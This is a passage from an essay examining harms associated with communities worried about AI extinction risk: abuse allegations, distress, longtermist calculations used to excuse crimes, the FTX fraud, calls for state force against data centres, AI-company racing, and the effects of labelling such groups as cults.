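In 2021 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, published an account of her time there, describing secrecy, talk of imminent catastrophe and a psychotic episode that put her in hospital. People who had known her at the time disagreed about the cause, and some blamed a small social circle outside the institute. Zoe Curzi had recently written about Leverage Research, a San Francisco organisation that hoped to improve the world through psychology. She said its members subjected one another to intense psychological sessions and came to fear that colleagues could harm them mentally. Leverage's director responded with a public letter of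 sympathy. The organisation had ties to effective altruism but did not mainly work on AI, so Curzi's account is better evidence about the surrounding culture than about fear of extinction.

In February 2023, *Time* magazine reported that seven women alleged sexual harassment, coercion or assault within effective altruism. Some said that shared houses and overlapping jobs made it hard to complain about an influential man. One of the men soon identified himself, apologised and resigned from the board of a leading charity in the movement. His admission is evidence beyond the women's testimony, but only in his case.

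These accounts establish that serious harm occurred and that mixing work, housing and romance made some of it worse. We don't know whether such harm was more common than in other small, ambitious communities, such as start-ups or political campaigns, because nobody has compared them. The accounts also don't show that belief in existential risk caused the harm, since a man with power over someone's career can harass them whatever he believes about AI.

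Distress is more directly connected to the belief. Kirchner's friends said he often spoke of AI killing his sister and that he was visibly under strain. A person who expects everyone to die within a few years may reasonably be frightened, but can also stop sleeping, give up a degree or lose touch with friends. Communities that treat constant alarm as a mark of seriousness make the distress worse.

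### When the stakes seem limitless

A deeper worry is that belief in existential risk could justify almost anything. In 2013 Nick Bostrom estimated that the Earth's future might hold at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives. Reducing the risk of losing that future by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. Someone who took this literally could conclude that killing a few people was justified if it reduced the risk even slightly.

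Émile Torres, who once held longtermist views, made this objection in essays published in 2021. Torres argued that longtermism combines a future of almost unlimited value, a threat to that future, and a morality that adds up harms and benefits. Movements that believed they were protecting a utopia have used the same combination to excuse terrible crimes. The argument requires only that some reader, now or later, take the calculations more seriously than the philosophers who made them, even if none of those philosophers recommends violence.

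Peter Singer gave a similar warning that year. His warning carries particular weight because he is a utilitarian who helped inspire effective altruism and had co-written an article urging more effort to prevent extinction. He feared that preoccupation with humanity's distant future could make every present problem seem almost insignificant and justify nearly any act that improved the odds of survival. He mentioned the crimes that Lenin and Stalin justified by the promise of communism, but added that he was not accusing any current writer of being willing to commit atrocities.

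The difficulty remains even if future generations are ignored, because an act that reduced the chance of everyone's death by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 of the people alive today.

Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud is the best-documented warning about this style of reasoning. He was a major donor to effective altruism, including work on AI safety. A jury convicted him in 2023 of fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, whose customers lost about $8 billion, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. His former colleague Caroline Ellison testified that he thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" didn't fit his utilitarian outlook. That explanation rests on one witness's testimony, and people also commit fraud without any such philosophy. If Ellison was right, though, he acted on the kind of reasoning Torres and Singer warned about, although their concern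 was violence rather than fraud.

One reply is that people should follow rules against violence and fraud even when their calculations seem to favour an exception. Someone who is angry, frightened or ambitious is a bad judge of when an exception is justified, and high stakes make mistakes more harmful. Effective altruism's leaders said much the same after FTX collapsed. PauseAI goes further and forbids its volunteers to do anything illegal, a rule they can follow without calculating anything.

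Another reply is that the same calculation can count against violence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on an AI company had a 1 in 1,000 chance of delaying AI enough to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Suppose it also had a 1 in 20 chance of discrediting the campaign for safety laws, which would raise the risk by a tenth of a point. The expected benefit is 0.001 points and the expected harm is 0.005 points, five times as much. Multiplying both figures by 10<sup>16</sup> future lives doesn't change that ratio, so the size of the stakes can't show whether an act would do more good than harm.

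Tan's article shows how the backlash works, because he used one man's alleged crime against an entire movement. But the argument that violence backfires deters people only while they believe it. A desperate person may stop believing it, as Kirchner apparently did, so the rule against violence is the safer defence.

In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large AI training runs and said that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Critics often cite the essay as proof that the movement accepts violence. Yudkowsky has also said that individuals should not use violence to stop AI, because it wouldn't work.

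These positions are consistent. Most people accept that a state may use force to uphold a law or treaty when a private citizen may not, because the rule is public, the offender can comply, and officials are accountable. Tan and other critics who treat the essay as incitement miss this distinction. But state force isn't necessarily safer, since sending one bomber over a nuclear power could lead to more deaths than all lone attackers in history have caused. People who think the risk from AI is low have good reason to find Yudkowsky's proposal frightening, and people who think it is high still have to ask whether such a treaty would lead to war.

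### Racing and emergency powers

People with money and authority can do far more harm than protesters. For example, fear may persuade them to build a dangerous technology before someone worse does. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which came out in a lawsuit, Sam Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI was founded that December. In 2021 several of its staff, including Dario Amodei, left to found Anthropic, partly because they wanted a company more focused on safety.

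Each founder may have been right to distrust the others and still have made the situation worse. Suppose a company working alone would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful rival enters, and both now hurry. The first company's risk rises to 14 percent, and the rival's is 8 percent. If each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is 11 percent, so the careful company has raised the risk by joining. With different numbers, its entry could have lowered the risk. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed such a race mathematically and found that extra competitors, and more knowledge of one another's progress, could increase the danger.

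If the danger is real, racing to build powerful AI is probably the most harmful conduct that concern about existential risk has encouraged; if not, it has mainly wasted money. Fear is also hard to separate from hope as a motive for racing. Amodei wants the better world he thinks powerful AI could bring, investors want profits, and Nvidia's chief executive, who advised the industry to run as fast as it could, wasn't speaking out of fear of extinction. The Trump administration races because it fears China. People who dismiss the danger also race, so fear of AI isn't necessary for racing, though it helped start two of the leading companies.

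Governments can also act recklessly when the stakes seem unlimited. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, the American vice-president Dick Cheney argued in November 2001 that the government had to respond to even a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. That rule leaves out the 99 percent chance that they were not, and the harm done by acting on a false alarm. Other officials of the period, none of whom belonged to anything like a sect, approved secret prisons and torture.

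A government that feared AI could make the same mistake by tracking every powerful chip without limiting who sees the data, or by ruling through emergency decrees that never expire. Hope can be a risk as well as fear, since even the people in Matthew Billet's survey who expected a good end were more willing to accept such measures. Courts, time limits and published evidence would make such powers less dangerous, and people who want strong rules on AI can ask for these safeguards too.

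### Could the word "cult" make matters worse?

According to the labelling theory that Stanley Cohen used, a group that outsiders call a cult may come to behave like one. Its members find it harder to get jobs or be taken seriously, and moderates leave because the label does them too much harm. Those who remain are more committed and more suspicious.

Parts of this process could happen to people worried about AI. The Trump adviser's memo that portrayed effective altruists as cultish could cost them influence in government. Elmore told Goldman the attack on Altman's home had left her organisation "really smeared". Sizemore said some members of Stop AI were anxious about being associated with it.

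So far, however, the organisations have mostly moved in the opposite direction. Elmore said that PauseAI vets its volunteers and controls its messages to avoid any link with extreme views. Stop AI said that it had removed both of its founders in 2025 and that its current leaders were deeply committed to nonviolence. Stigma seems to have made PauseAI more cautious, perhaps because an organisation has a reason to prove its critics wrong if it depends on public support and hasn't given up on the public. But most of this evidence comes from the organisations themselves, and the memo is only a few months old.

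The label might have mattered most for the Zizians, but national notoriety can't have caused the six deaths, because the name became widely known only through press coverage in early 2025, after all of them had happened. Other rationalists began rejecting the group years earlier, which could have deepened its isolation. The rejection could equally have been a sensible response to people who were already frightening. Nobody can tell how much it contributed without knowing how LaSota's friends would have behaved if the community had kept them close.

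Excluding someone also has a drawback that Cohen's theory would predict. Lubrano advised people to engage with groups that oppose AI, because the Luddites, English textile workers who attacked machinery in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to them. Protest groups face a similar choice with their own members. Stop AI had good reason to expel Kirchner after the alleged assault, but the people most likely to notice if he became dangerous then lost sight of him. Its firm answer to Moreno-Gama kept talk of violence off the forum, but by the group's account he never posted there again.
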